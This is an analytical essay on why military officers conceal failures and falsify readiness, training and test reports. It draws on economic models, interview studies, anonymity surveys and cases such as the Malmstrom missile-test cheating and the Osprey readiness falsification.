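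The study is theoretical, and Levitt and Snyder say they lacked the systematic data to test it directly. One of their examples is the "militaristic organization" of most police departments, where officers deal only with their direct superiors and punishments are severe when problems come to light. They think this almost guarantees that officers will not pass bad news up, but that a police chief may lose little by not hearing it. The second point is less convincing for an army, which needs to know which of its units can fight before it sends them.

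### Yes men

Subordinates may also distort reports when no failure has occurred. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the supervisor judges their performance subjectively.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a boss who has a rough estimate of some quantity and asks an employee to investigate it. She cannot see how carefully he works, and nobody will ever learn the true answer, so she can only compare his answer with her own. Because careful work usually lands closer to the truth, and therefore to her estimate, than a lazy guess does, she rewards him for agreeing with her. But if he can find out what she thinks, he can earn the reward by repeating it.

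A colonel who believes a new radio works well may sincerely want an honest trial. If the trial goes badly, he has to decide whether the radio is poor or the captain tested it carelessly, and his belief in the radio inclines him to blame the captain. The captain can foresee this. Reporting the result therefore risks blame, even though the captain has done nothing wrong and the colonel has no wish to punish bad news.

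Prendergast found that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. That may be true of firms that can write such contracts, but a colonel has only four boxes to tick and a limited supply of top marks, so he has little room to adjust anyone's incentives. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, found that rewarding an adviser for doing research still gives her a reason to misreport how strong her findings are, though not which way they point.

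Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to Prendergast's account. If bosses wanted independent answers, they would keep their opinions secret until they had them, yet bosses with yes men usually make their views plain. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with him. In a chain of command, that would give commanders at every level except perhaps the top a reason to make their opinions known.

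### When silence should count as bad news

So far the captain's superiors have been fairly passive, but a shrewd colonel would ask why a captain had said nothing. Two economists showed in 1981 that this suspicion can lead to full disclosure. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. He can withhold the number but cannot lie about it. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with even three apples he would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six. He gains nothing by being vague, so he tells them the number.

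Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any piece of his data but cannot falsify it. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. By this logic, a colonel could get captains to send every figure by treating each missing one as the worst possible, without having to punish them for withholding it.

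The argument depends on two assumptions that often fail in an army. The first is that nobody can lie, but our captain has to put some number on the form, and he can write 100. The second is that the listener knows the other person has information to report. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted his apples, and Milgrom states that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

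Suppose 10 of 100 companies have each had a dangerous weapons accident that hurt nobody. Two captains report theirs and eight do not. The colonel has heard nothing from 98 captains, 90 of whom had nothing to report. Treating silence as guilt would mean wrongly blaming those 90, so a fair colonel gives every silent captain the benefit of the doubt, including the eight who hid an accident. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) uses the same kind of uncertainty to explain why corporate managers withhold information that would cost the firm nothing to release. The colonel could make every captain sign a statement that no accident has occurred, but he could not check those statements.

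Subordinates can also hide failures when a superior has limited attention. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only some of a salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable items. A colonel who has time for only five of 20 figures should therefore expect to see the best five, and assume that the other 15 are no better than the worst of those.

Real people may not be that suspicious. In the laboratory experiments of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, people disclosed favourable private information and tended to withhold unfavourable information. Recipients were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. A colonel gets that feedback only when hidden failures come to light, so he gets the least from the units that are best at hiding them.

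### What the calculation leaves out

The captain in the model cares only about his own career. Most officers also care about honour, and even a little concern for it can change the result. If lying would trouble the captain as much as a penalty of 3, hiding the failure is equivalent to a penalty of 11 in the starting case, so he reports it. But the same captain would hide the failure if the penalty for reporting it were 20. An honest officer corps can therefore report failures when the penalty for admitting them is moderate and still hide them when it is severe.

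Loyalty can lead a commander to report a failure or to hide it. He may report a shortage because his soldiers would suffer from it in combat, or conceal one to protect a sergeant who made an understandable mistake. Sharing the danger encourages reporting. Levitt and Snyder remark that nobody needs to worry whether an airline pilot will report a fault in his aircraft, because he flies in it too.

Officers can misreport out of habit, without weighing the consequences. If every company has reported 100 percent for years, a new captain may write 100 too, and may keep doing so after a more forgiving colonel arrives. The model would wrongly predict that he changes his behaviour as soon as R falls.

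Self-deception is harder to deal with, because penalties for lying do not deter a captain who believes what he writes. He may persuade himself that the 17 soldiers are as good as trained, since they will finish next week. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models how such denial spreads through organisations. It finds that denial is contagious when it harms other people, because people have more reason to ignore their own prospects when their colleagues' wishful thinking makes those prospects worse. Harsher penalties for hiding failures could make self-deception worse by giving the captain another reason not to check how many of his soldiers are trained.

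## Do officers hide failures, and is punishment the reason?

Officers do hide failures, and many have told researchers how, but nobody knows how often it happens. Fear of punishment is one reason. Officers also file false reports because they have more tasks than time or think nobody will use the reports.

### What officers told Wong and Gerras

The best-known evidence comes from *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), which begins with the Army's mandatory training. A 2002 War College study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Ten years later the Army's Inspector General looked at 16 locations where companies were preparing for deployment and found none where the companies could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks.

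An overloaded captain usually still has to confirm that his company has done everything. Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers and some civilians to find out how officers dealt with this. They met captains at Fort Benning and Fort Lee, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders at Carlisle Barracks.

Officers often began the discussions with firm denials, but after about 20 minutes they would mention "fudging" or "checking the box". One captain described a 15-minute online course that his soldiers had to take before a deployment. They did not have enough computers, so a nine-man squad would pick its smartest soldier to take the course repeatedly until everyone had a certificate. Another captain said that when he was new to his platoon, he walked in on his sergeant printing certificates with soldiers' names on them. A third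 said that his headquarters conducted its quarterly training in preventing sexual assault by telling platoons to gather around the radio and then announcing, "Don't touch girls."

Officers gave similar accounts of other reports. One captain had reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he believed they would all break down if anybody told him to move them. A colonel in Iraq had orders to inspect 150 polling sites, which he said was impossible, and his unit filled in the spreadsheet anyway. Evaluations also lead to false statements. A rater must counsel each officer he rates within 30 days and then every quarter, and the officer, the rater and the senior rater all sign to confirm that this happened. According to Wong and Gerras, most of these meetings never take place, and officers invent the dates, taking care to avoid weekends.

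The most consequential example concerned the Iraqi and Afghan units that American forces were training, because senior officials were using those units' readiness ratings to decide how soon American troops could withdraw. One colonel said that his partner unit's ratings fell when he arrived and rose when he was ready to leave. *Lying to Ourselves*, which the retired general David Barno and the scholar Nora Bensahel wrote for War on the Rocks in response to the study, describes a yearly cycle in which ratings climbed during each American tour and plummeted when the next unit took over. If American training had caused the rise, the next unit should have found its partners at roughly the level where the last one had left them. Some of the drop may have been honest, because newcomers can be stricter judges. But commanders also benefited from showing improvement, which gave them a reason to rate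 their partners low on arrival and high on departure, so the true level may have been somewhere in between.

Staff officers in the Pentagon knew that much of the data reaching them was wrong. When asked whether units sent in inaccurate figures, one replied, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there." False reports can do harm even when they fool nobody. Suppose ten companies each report 100 percent, but three are really at 80. A staff officer who marks every figure down to 94 will get the average right but still not know which three companies need help.

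### How far these discussions can be trusted

Wong and Gerras say that most Army officers routinely lie. Their evidence cannot support "most", because they did not draw a random sample. They also did not count false reports, so we cannot tell whether a typical captain falsifies one form in five or one in a hundred. They had no comparison group, such as officers with light workloads or unusually forgiving commanders, which might have shown why officers lie. They did not check the officers' stories against records.

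The setting may have affected the answers too. One officer referred to "anybody in this room", so at least some discussions took place in groups. Once one person has confessed, the others may feel free to be honest, or may feel they need a good story of their own.

Even so, this is better evidence than the War College had in 1970, when officers mostly described other people's reports. Many of the officers Wong and Gerras met described what they had done themselves, and a captain gains little by telling two War College professors that he exaggerated the condition of his vehicles. These admissions came from several ranks and posts, and they establish that false reporting was familiar and that many officers regarded it as normal. To learn how much information goes missing, researchers need an independent way to check the reports.

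### Measuring what people leave out

Health researchers have tested whether soldiers hide problems by asking them the same questions with and without their names. In 2008, soldiers from one US infantry brigade filled in the Army's routine health form after a tour in Iraq. The form carries the soldier's name so that the Army can offer treatment. Researchers invited 2,500 of these soldiers to answer an anonymous survey as well, and 1,712 did. The anonymous answers showed depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts at two to four times the rate on the named forms. In *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*, Fox News quoted one of the researchers, Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Warner, as saying that soldiers worried about how seeking help would affect their careers and how others would see them.

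Soldiers with symptoms may have been more willing to take part in the anonymous survey, which would exaggerate the gap. Only about a fifth of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD said they had been uncomfortable answering the named form honestly. That seems too few to explain such a large gap, so some soldiers may have underreported their symptoms without thinking of it as dishonest.

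In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) dealt with the problem of volunteers by handing out named and anonymous questionnaires alternately to British personnel in Iraq. Of the 612 people they approached, 611 took part. Fifteen of the 311 people with usable anonymous answers had probable PTSD (4.8 percent), compared with five of the 294 who gave their names (1.7 percent). For common mental disorders, the rates were 22.9 percent in the anonymous group and 18.1 percent in the named group, a difference that could easily be chance. The PTSD result depends on only 20 people, so its exact size is uncertain. The researchers had promised both groups that commanders would never see their answers, so a form that does go to the employer might suppress more reporting.

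*Mental health screening amongst police officers* compared officers' answers to their employer with the same officers' answers to an independent organisation's anonymous survey. The officers disclosed only about three-quarters of their symptoms to the employer. Constables and senior constables disclosed less than 65 percent, and officers with the most severe symptoms were the most likely to under-report. If readiness reports worked the same way, the units in the worst condition would send the least accurate figures.

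*Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* compared medical records with the forms that US service members completed before going to Afghanistan in 2007. The forms asked whether they had sought counselling or care in the past year. More than half of those with a recent mental health diagnosis gave no indication of it. Some may have misunderstood the question, but it is hard to believe that over half did.

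Soldiers also fail to report physical injuries. Smith, Westrick and colleagues (2016), in *Underreporting of Musculoskeletal Injuries in the US Army*, gave an anonymous survey to 1,388 soldiers, about 40 percent of an infantry brigade. To encourage honesty, they left an empty seat between soldiers and separated junior soldiers from sergeants and officers. The soldiers described 3,202 injuries from the previous 12 months and said they had not reported 1,566 of them, or 49 percent, to a medical provider. Only 6 percent of soldiers said they had exaggerated an injury. The most common reasons for not reporting an injury were fear for future career opportunities and a wish to avoid a "profile", a medical order restricting what a soldier may do.

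The 49 percent includes many cases that were not concealment. Smith and colleagues counted any ache, pain or discomfort that lasted more than seven days, and they treated a soldier who told only the unit's medic as not having reported it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Injuries During Army Basic Military Training* shows how much the count depends on the definition. Among 646 Australian recruits, physiotherapists recorded injuries in 235, observers at training sessions recorded them in 365, and 542 recruits reported a problem in a daily questionnaire. Many of the 542 probably had sore legs and didn't think they needed a physiotherapist.

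### How hiding a symptom differs from hiding a mission failure

A soldier's bad knee is partly his own business. He may honestly think it will heal, and he bears most of the pain if it doesn't. A captain has a plain duty to report untrained soldiers, because their training is the Army's business. He also can't hide them alone, as the soldier can hide his knee. At least 17 soldiers and probably a sergeant know that his report of 100 percent trained is false.

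Admitting a health problem also has different consequences from admitting a failure. A doctor who restricts a soldier's duties is trying to protect him, while a colonel who gives a captain a poor rating is judging him. The soldier may still see the restriction as a penalty, because it separates him from his unit and might affect his career.

So we cannot estimate from these studies how many readiness reports are false. The studies do show that people in uniform withhold information when their names are attached to it and disclosing it might harm them. They also help test explanations, since some of the reasons officers give for false training reports do not apply to a health form.

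### Overwork and fear

Overwork explains why some training didn't happen, but not why officers reported that it had. It is the explanation officers gave Wong and Gerras most readily, and the figures of 297 and 256 days make it hard to dismiss, because some training was bound to be missed. But writing 86 on a form takes no longer than writing 100, so an overworked captain who writes 100 must have some other reason for doing so.

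Several officers attributed false reports to the reaction an honest one would bring. One explained that a company commander who truthfully reports 85 percent when all the others have reported success is seen as the bad leader who failed. Another compared officers to vultures waiting for the one who tells the truth. On this account, captains fall short because of their workload and hide it because of the reaction they expect. If so, headquarters could reduce false reports either by asking for less, which would leave captains with fewer shortfalls to hide, or by accepting 85 percent, which would let them report the shortfalls they had.

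War on the Rocks attributes much of the growth in workload to technology. Headquarters once had to request information by courier, radio or telephone, which limited how much it could ask for. In Afghanistan, a lieutenant at a remote outpost could receive demands for several detailed reports a day. Technology has probably made the problem worse, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a captain told the War College in 1970, before officers had email, that they had to lie to meet impossible demands.

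Some officers misreported events that were nobody's fault. Units in Iraq and Afghanistan had to prepare a "storyboard", a PowerPoint account with pictures, after every contact with the enemy. A senior officer told Wong and Gerras that people left contacts unreported because they considered the storyboards useless and did not want the hassle. A captain admitted that after a couple of months he was pasting together old ones, because he might have only four hours between missions and preferred to spend them planning. A shorter form might have changed this, but a more forgiving commander would not have, because the captain was not hiding a failure.

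The best evidence that fear matters comes from the Navy. *Cannibals, Gun-deckers, and Good Idea Fairies*, an essay by an ethics professor who interviewed US Navy officers, describes a commodore who lost his temper with his subordinates because a new communications system did not work on several aircraft. At the next meeting, every one of them reported the system as "green" (fully working), although on some aircraft it could maintain communications for only four minutes. They had learned how the commodore reacted to bad news, and nothing in the account suggests that their workload had changed between the two meetings.

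In another of the essay's stories, a crew who feared their captain's temper deceived him about how many of the ship's aircraft were out of action. A visiting admiral saw rust holes the size of a fist. These are a few secondhand anecdotes, and interviewers tend to remember the vivid ones. The essay also reports that some naval communities follow the rules better than others, apparently because of their culture or better funding, so fear and overwork could both be causes.

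A superior can also order the concealment. One naval captain planned to let inspectors see his ship's real shortages instead of borrowing parts from other ships, but his commodore told him to "pound sand" and borrow the parts.

The health studies also suggest that people conceal things even when they aren't overworked, because ticking "yes" takes no longer than ticking "no". Treatment does take time, though, and about a third of the British personnel agreed that getting time off for it was difficult. About 41 percent thought seeking help would harm their careers.

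### Ethical fading

Wong and Gerras were struck by how little many false reports troubled the officers who made them. They attribute this to ethical fading, a term from the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick for when people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer in this state ticks the box without weighing honesty against his career.

Several things are thought to contribute to this. Euphemisms help, since "prioritizing" sounds better than lying, and so does repetition. The first time an officer confirms he has read an 1,800-word computer policy he has only glanced at, he may feel a twinge of guilt, but by the hundredth time he feels nothing. Distance from the lie also matters, according to Wong and Gerras. They think most officers would be extremely uncomfortable telling a superior in person that their unit had completed training it had not done, but would find it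 easier to tick a box saying so.

*Straight Talk*, an experiment on electronic communication, complicates the point about distance. Its 117 participants had to give a "student", who was working with the experimenters, good or bad news about himself or herself. They distorted the bad news less when they wrote by computer than when they spoke. Distance made honesty easier by sparing them an awkward scene, but they had no failure of their own to hide. A captain with 17 untrained soldiers does, and may find that the same distance makes it easier to lie. The experiment therefore does not refute Wong and Gerras, but it shows that a form can help people be honest as well as dishonest.

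The discussions are ambiguous evidence for ethical fading. An officer who spends 20 minutes denying that he misreports, and then cheerfully describes doing it, may never have thought of it as lying. Or he may have known all along and been waiting to see whether it was safe to admit it. Officers who invent counselling dates make sure that none falls on a weekend, which suggests that they know they are lying.

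Many officers also justified false reports by saying that a requirement was too stupid to deserve an honest answer, and others said they had lied for their soldiers. After a bomb injured a platoon leader and the officer arriving to replace him, a captain falsified how far one of them had been from the blast to prevent an evacuation that would have left the platoon without a leader. The captain was hiding a medical problem, but he does not seem to have been protecting himself. Such stories are a reason to doubt that self-interest explains every false report, although people prefer to tell stories in which they lied for somebody else.

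Ethical fading better explains why false reporting continues than why it began. Wong and Gerras suppose that officers first misreport under pressure and later grow numb to it. If they are right, this numbness helps explain why misreporting can continue after a harsh commander leaves.

### Ambition

An officer who wants promotion has more to lose by admitting a problem. William Read tested this idea outside the armed forces in *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), a study of 52 pairs at three companies, each made up of a manager and his superior. He asked both how difficult various problems were for the manager. Where they disagreed, he inferred that the manager had not kept his superior properly informed.

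In one study, the more a manager wanted to advance, the more he and his superior tended to disagree about the manager's problems. Ambitious managers who trusted their superiors communicated more accurately than those who did not. The study was correlational, however, and disagreement is an imperfect measure of concealment. The superior may not have been listening, or the ambitious manager may have underestimated his problems out of overconfidence.

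*The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, a later study of senior civilian employees of the US Army, did not confirm that the relationship with one's superior matters so much. It used a questionnaire to measure how inclined the employees were to distort bad news, and found no conclusive link with the quality of that relationship or with any of three personality traits. But a questionnaire about hypothetical reports may not capture how people behave after a real failure of their own.

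The same pressure may affect generals. In *Loyalty and Dissent*, Barno and Bensahel (2019) argue that newly promoted generals and admirals stay quiet partly because they have rarely failed, nearly all want to rise further, and a small group of senior officers controls their prospects. This is opinion, though Barno has been a general. They also mention the pressure to be a team player and the advice to "stay in your lane", meaning leave other people's subjects alone. An officer could yield to that pressure or follow that advice out of loyalty or deference, without thinking about promotion.

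When top ratings are scarce, missing one can feel like a penalty, so ambition is hard to separate from fear of punishment. The managers Read studied could have kept problems to themselves for either reason.

### Reluctance to give anyone bad news

People hold back bad news even when they have done nothing wrong. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment in which Rosen and Tesser demonstrated it. Each of 36 subjects learned that another participant, who was out of the room, should phone home for some news, either good or bad. When that person came in, 35 of the 36 mentioned the message. Of the subjects with good news, 82 percent also said it was good, but only 26 percent of those with bad news said it was bad, even after the other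 person had asked whether there was anything else.

In a 1972 follow-up, subjects told a neutral third person whether the news was good or bad 85 percent of the time. They told the person it concerned every time when it was good, but only half the time when it was bad. They were evidently more reluctant to share bad news with the person it concerned than with someone else.

The effect does not seem to require a face-to-face meeting either. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The finders did not know the recipients and had little reason to fear for their careers, yet when the message was important, they returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news in every city except Madrid.

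People may withhold bad news partly out of concern for the person who would receive it. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share it averaged 5.4 when the friend had failed and 2.3 when the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted this reluctance much better than fear of being blamed. That is unsurprising when the story involves a close friend, and the students were only imagining what they would do.

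A captain reporting to a colonel is in a different position, because the failure is his own and the colonel has power over him. The reluctance that Rosen and Tesser found probably makes reporting somewhat harder for him, but concern for the colonel's feelings is unlikely to be his main worry about reporting 86 percent.

A clear duty to deliver news also seems to change how people behave. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers who chose how to pass on budget decisions. The researchers expected them to avoid delivering bad news in person, but they chose a face-to-face meeting for it more often than a memo or a telephone call. The students had not caused the bad news, and their instructions did not let them withhold it.

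### Better hospital units with more errors

Amy Edmondson's research in hospitals is the best-known evidence that a group's climate affects what its members report. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared medication errors across eight hospital units. The units with better relationships and more supportive nurse managers had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected better-led units to have fewer errors.

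Good leadership was very unlikely to be causing nurses to give patients the wrong drugs. Edmondson concluded that nurses in the better units were more willing to talk about mistakes, while nurses elsewhere kept quiet because they expected blame. She later studied teams in a manufacturing company and used the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or asking for help.

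Eight units are a small sample, and Edmondson did not assign the managers to them at random. Her findings are still a serious warning against ranking commanders by the number of failures they report. The battalion with the most reported failures may be the worst in the division or the most honest, and a general cannot tell which from the count alone.

Her work is less useful for distinguishing between causes, because psychological safety covers several of them. A nurse who keeps quiet may fear dismissal, a scolding, or looking foolish in front of colleagues. The British survey in Iraq suggests that embarrassment matters. Among people who answered anonymously, 47 percent said that they would be seen as weak if they sought help for a mental health problem, compared with 34 percent of those who gave their names. The share who expected harm to their careers was about the same in both groups.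 Personnel were apparently less willing to admit to shame when they gave their names, so surveys that identify respondents may underestimate it. The survey does not show that shame stopped more people from seeking help.

Climate surveys have a related weakness. Wong and Gerras cite an Army survey of more than 20,000 people in which 93 percent said that the Army's values, which include honour and integrity, fitted their own. The officers who described false reports to them also generally thought of themselves as honest, so a high score can coexist with a great deal of misreporting. Similarly, the single complaint that people remember from the 1995 survey could have been made even if there was very little misreporting. It would be more useful to ask a captain what happened the last time his company fell short, what figure he reported, and what his commander did about it.

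### Telling the causes apart

Punishment cannot explain all withheld information, since captains skipped storyboards to save time and strangers failed to post bad news on a card. Civilian workers also conceal injuries, at rates as high as 65 percent in some studies according to Smith and colleagues, so concealing injuries does not require a military promotion system. Overwork cannot explain a false answer that takes as long to write as a true one. For ordinary training reports, the most likely explanation is that impossible demands cause the shortfalls and officers hide them because of the reaction they expect to honest figures.

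These studies cannot show how much each cause contributes, because none of them varied the penalty. Fear and colleagues varied whether answers were anonymous, and Edmondson compared managers whose units may have differed in many other ways.

Drawing on Barno's recollections, he and Bensahel write in War on the Rocks that after Vietnam, leaders often told junior officers that they could survive failing an inspection but not a failure of integrity, and that by 1991 the Army had largely recovered its ethical standards. If so, punishing lying more severely than failure may have made officers more honest. But the Army changed in many other ways over those years, including the end of the draft, and officers were complaining about zero defects again by 1995.

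A general could test fairly simply whether fear of punishment leads captains to file false reports. He could pick half of his battalions at random and promise their captains that an honest shortfall in training would not count against them, without changing anyone's workload. Auditors would count the trained soldiers in every company and compare the totals with the captains' reports. If false reports fell quickly in the chosen battalions, fear of punishment was probably the main cause. A slow fall would suggest that habit or ethical fading had played a part, or that captains were waiting to see whether the general would keep his promise. If captains still reported 100 percent while top ratings went to those with the best figures, a promise not to punish them was not enough to stop false reporting.

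## What happened where failures went unreported?

Without such an experiment, the most detailed evidence comes from official investigations, because investigators can search phones, read e-mails and check reports against records. They did this at an American missile base and a Marine Corps air station. The evidence from Vietnam, Ukraine and a British armoured-vehicle programme is thinner. In the US Seventh Fleet, the main problem seems instead to have been that senior officers did not act on warnings they received.

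### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

The 341st Missile Wing at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana is responsible for 150 nuclear missiles. In 2013 each of its launch officers, known as missileers, took three written tests a month of about 30 questions each. The pass mark was 90 percent, so an officer could get three questions wrong. But Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said in the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) that test scores had in some cases been the only difference between officers who were promoted and those who were not.

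Ranking officers this way makes the pass mark almost irrelevant. In a squadron where most people score 100, an officer who gets one question wrong passes comfortably but ranks near the bottom. Hardly anyone could keep up perfect scores honestly. An officer who knew 99 percent of the answers would get full marks on about three tests in four, but would have only about a one in 50,000 chance of getting them on all 36 tests in a year.

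So missileers shared the answers. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the command responsible for the missiles, said that four officers were at the centre of a ring that exchanged test material by phone, including a photograph of a classified answer. The phones held signs of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. Lowther (2015), drawing on his time with the investigating team, wrote in *A year later* that nobody had cheated in order to pass. That is plausible, though it is hard to know how officers would have scored without up to two years of help. According to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Scores Fell Flat During Alleged Cheating*, records obtained by the Associated Press show that scores in the summer of 2013 were among the lowest of the year, even though dozens of officers were allegedly cheating at the time. The Air Force replied that the tests vary from month to month.

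The missileers therefore hid a handful of wrong answers, which an instructor could have used to see what each officer needed to practise. Wilson said that fear of failure had kept airmen from identifying and correcting their weaknesses. Guiberson (2015), in *Spiraling Down to Perfection?*, adds that commanders can no longer pick out their best officers when everybody has a perfect score. They have to rely on impressions instead, and the officers they pass over may suspect favouritism.

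An honest score of 97 carried no formal penalty, but it put an officer at a disadvantage in the competition for promotion. Edward Warren, a former missile officer quoted in GBH's *To stop cheating, nuclear officers ditch the grades* (2014), described the choice as either taking your lumps and not having much of a career, or joining in the cheating. Strong test-takers also felt obliged out of loyalty to help weaker ones, and missileers told investigators that there were "different levels of cheating".

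The Air Force discovered the cheating by accident, when agents investigating drug use found test answers on missileers' phones. They eventually implicated 98 officers, half of the base's about 200 missileers, for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it. A team under Lieutenant General Holmes reviewed 88 of the cases and substantiated 79. Criminal investigators kept the other ten, which involved classified material.

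James said that things could have been very different if just one person had spoken up. She was probably right, but silence was an offence, so missileers who had already kept quiet could not speak up without admitting their own wrongdoing. A captain who wants to correct last month's false figure has the same problem.

According to Lowther, sixteen officers lost pay and received a reprimand, and most of the others got milder letters. Nine commanders and senior officers lost their posts and the wing commander resigned, although none of them had taken part. Wilson said they should have known what their crews were doing.

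Whether commanders knew about the cheating is disputed. The investigators found no commander who knew about the specific cheating. But in their survey of missile officers, described in the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, 60.2 percent agreed to some degree that squadron leaders were aware of improper behaviour, and another 10.4 percent would not answer. "Improper behaviour" could include much more than sharing test answers. Holmes's team concluded that leaders had pressed for very high scores while tacitly condoning those who "take care of" junior crew members. It also found evidence that instructors at the training base in California had led students to expect help on tests at their first posting. If so, many lieutenants arrived at Malmstrom thinking such help was normal.

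Wilson blamed a culture of perfection across the missile force, but he also said the incident would probably never have happened without a few individuals at Malmstrom. Reporters asked him why a cultural problem would have led to cheating at only one of three bases. He replied that the Air Force had asked every crew member whether he knew of any compromised tests, and had found nothing elsewhere. Those denials are weak evidence, because investigators had caught the Malmstrom officers by reading their phones rather than by asking them, and officers who were hiding wrong answers to protect their careers were unlikely to volunteer that they had cheated. Former officers also told NPR that there had been cheating at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming.

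### The Osprey squadron at New River

The MV-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. In 2000 the Marine Corps had one Osprey squadron, at New River in North Carolina, and two crashes that year killed 23 Marines. According to CBS News' *Top Marines In Osprey Cover-Up?* (2001), the Marines had to show that at least 75 percent of their Ospreys could fly on a given day (the mission-capable rate) before the Pentagon would approve full production of 360 aircraft, at a cost of nearly $30 billion.

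On 12 January 2001 an unsigned letter and a tape reached the office of the Secretary of the Navy. The writer, who described himself as a mechanic, said the squadron had for more than two years reported aircraft as fully mission capable when they could not fly. On the tape, the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Odin Fred Leberman, told his subordinates they needed to lie because "this program is in jeopardy." Unnamed senior officials quoted in *Officials* (Burns 2001) said Leberman admitted the next day that he had done essentially what was on the tape. His superiors removed him within a week.

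The Pentagon's Inspector General then investigated for six months, and his staff conducted 700 interviews and examined 3,000 maintenance documents and more than 219,000 e-mails. Their findings, summarised in CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey* (2001), were narrower than the mechanic's accusation. They dated the falsification from 20 December 2000, nine days after the second crash, to 11 January 2001, the day before the letter arrived. The falsification therefore could not have caused either crash. Leberman had felt pressure from his superiors, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them had told him to falsify anything. Several officers below him knew about the falsification and did nothing.

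The mechanic alleged two years of false entries, but the investigators found three weeks. He may have exaggerated, or earlier false entries may have been harder to prove. In November 2000, before the falsification that the investigators found, Brigadier General James Amos told a fellow general by e-mail that the mission-capable rate for the first part of the month was 26.7 percent. He called this a "bad story" and asked him to keep it close. Nine days later Amos told the press that the average for the first 13 days of November was 73.2 percent. He stood by both numbers and attributed any discrepancy to new software. The Inspector General's finding does not contradict him, but anyone in the squadron who heard both numbers could tell that the generals preferred the higher one.

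Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, the head of Marine aviation, denied that Leberman had been under pressure to improve his rates. In the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2001), he remarked that many people "perceive pressure on the highway of life". He and the Inspector General could both be right, since a commander who can see the target, the crashes and the production decision doesn't need an order to lie.

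McCorkle also compared inflating the rate to a taxi owner saying 80 percent of his taxis are running when only 70 percent are. The running taxis are no worse for it, he said, and the owner just looks better. He meant this to reassure people about safety, but minutes later he explained why the Marines need accurate rates. When an aircraft has a readiness problem, he said, his job is to find the cause and fix it, whether that takes money or parts. An inflated rate makes it harder to ask for those parts because it counts some aircraft as ready when they aren't.

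Leberman's words on the tape suggest he was trying to save the aircraft. He may also have been protecting himself, but the investigators did not report that anyone had threatened his career over a low rate. Wanting to save the aircraft would make him harder to deter than the self-interested captain in the earlier model, because a commander who thinks he is lying for the Corps may accept some risk to himself.

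The punishments were light. *Three Marine officers found liable in Osprey investigation* (Barisic, 2001) reported that the Marines found three of the eight accused officers in violation. Leberman received a letter of reprimand for dereliction of duty and conduct unbecoming an officer, but his superiors cleared him of making false official statements. The colonel above him also received a letter of reprimand, because he should have known about the false reports. A captain who had known about them was not punished, and the major general commanding the wing was among the five officers cleared.

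The figures were still unreliable after that. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *MV-22 Squadrons Could Improve Reporting of Mission Capability Rates and Readiness* (2013) found errors in how commanders had computed the rates at five of the six squadrons reviewed. Such errors, even if unintentional, make deliberate falsification harder to detect.

### Counting the dead in Vietnam

For some years, American strategy in Vietnam rested on attrition. General William Westmoreland hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which his forces would kill, capture or deter enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. Units therefore counted enemy dead, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted numbers that showed progress.

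Douglas Kinnard served two tours in Vietnam, the second as a general, and later became a political scientist. He once overheard a senior general discussing the body count with a colonel who commanded a brigade. According to *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), the colonel said the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, and the general replied that brigade commanders weren't, implying that the colonel could be replaced.

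Under this threat, a low count would have put the colonel's job at risk, even though he had not lost a battle and the enemy might have left his area because he was doing well. He could raise the count without finding any more Viet Cong soldiers.

In 1974 Kinnard sent a 60-question survey to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Frank Jones, a scholar at the US Army War College, writes that 64 percent, or about 110 men, completed it. Of these, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent thought that the kill ratio, a related measure, was a misleading guide to progress. One general called the immensity of the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army".

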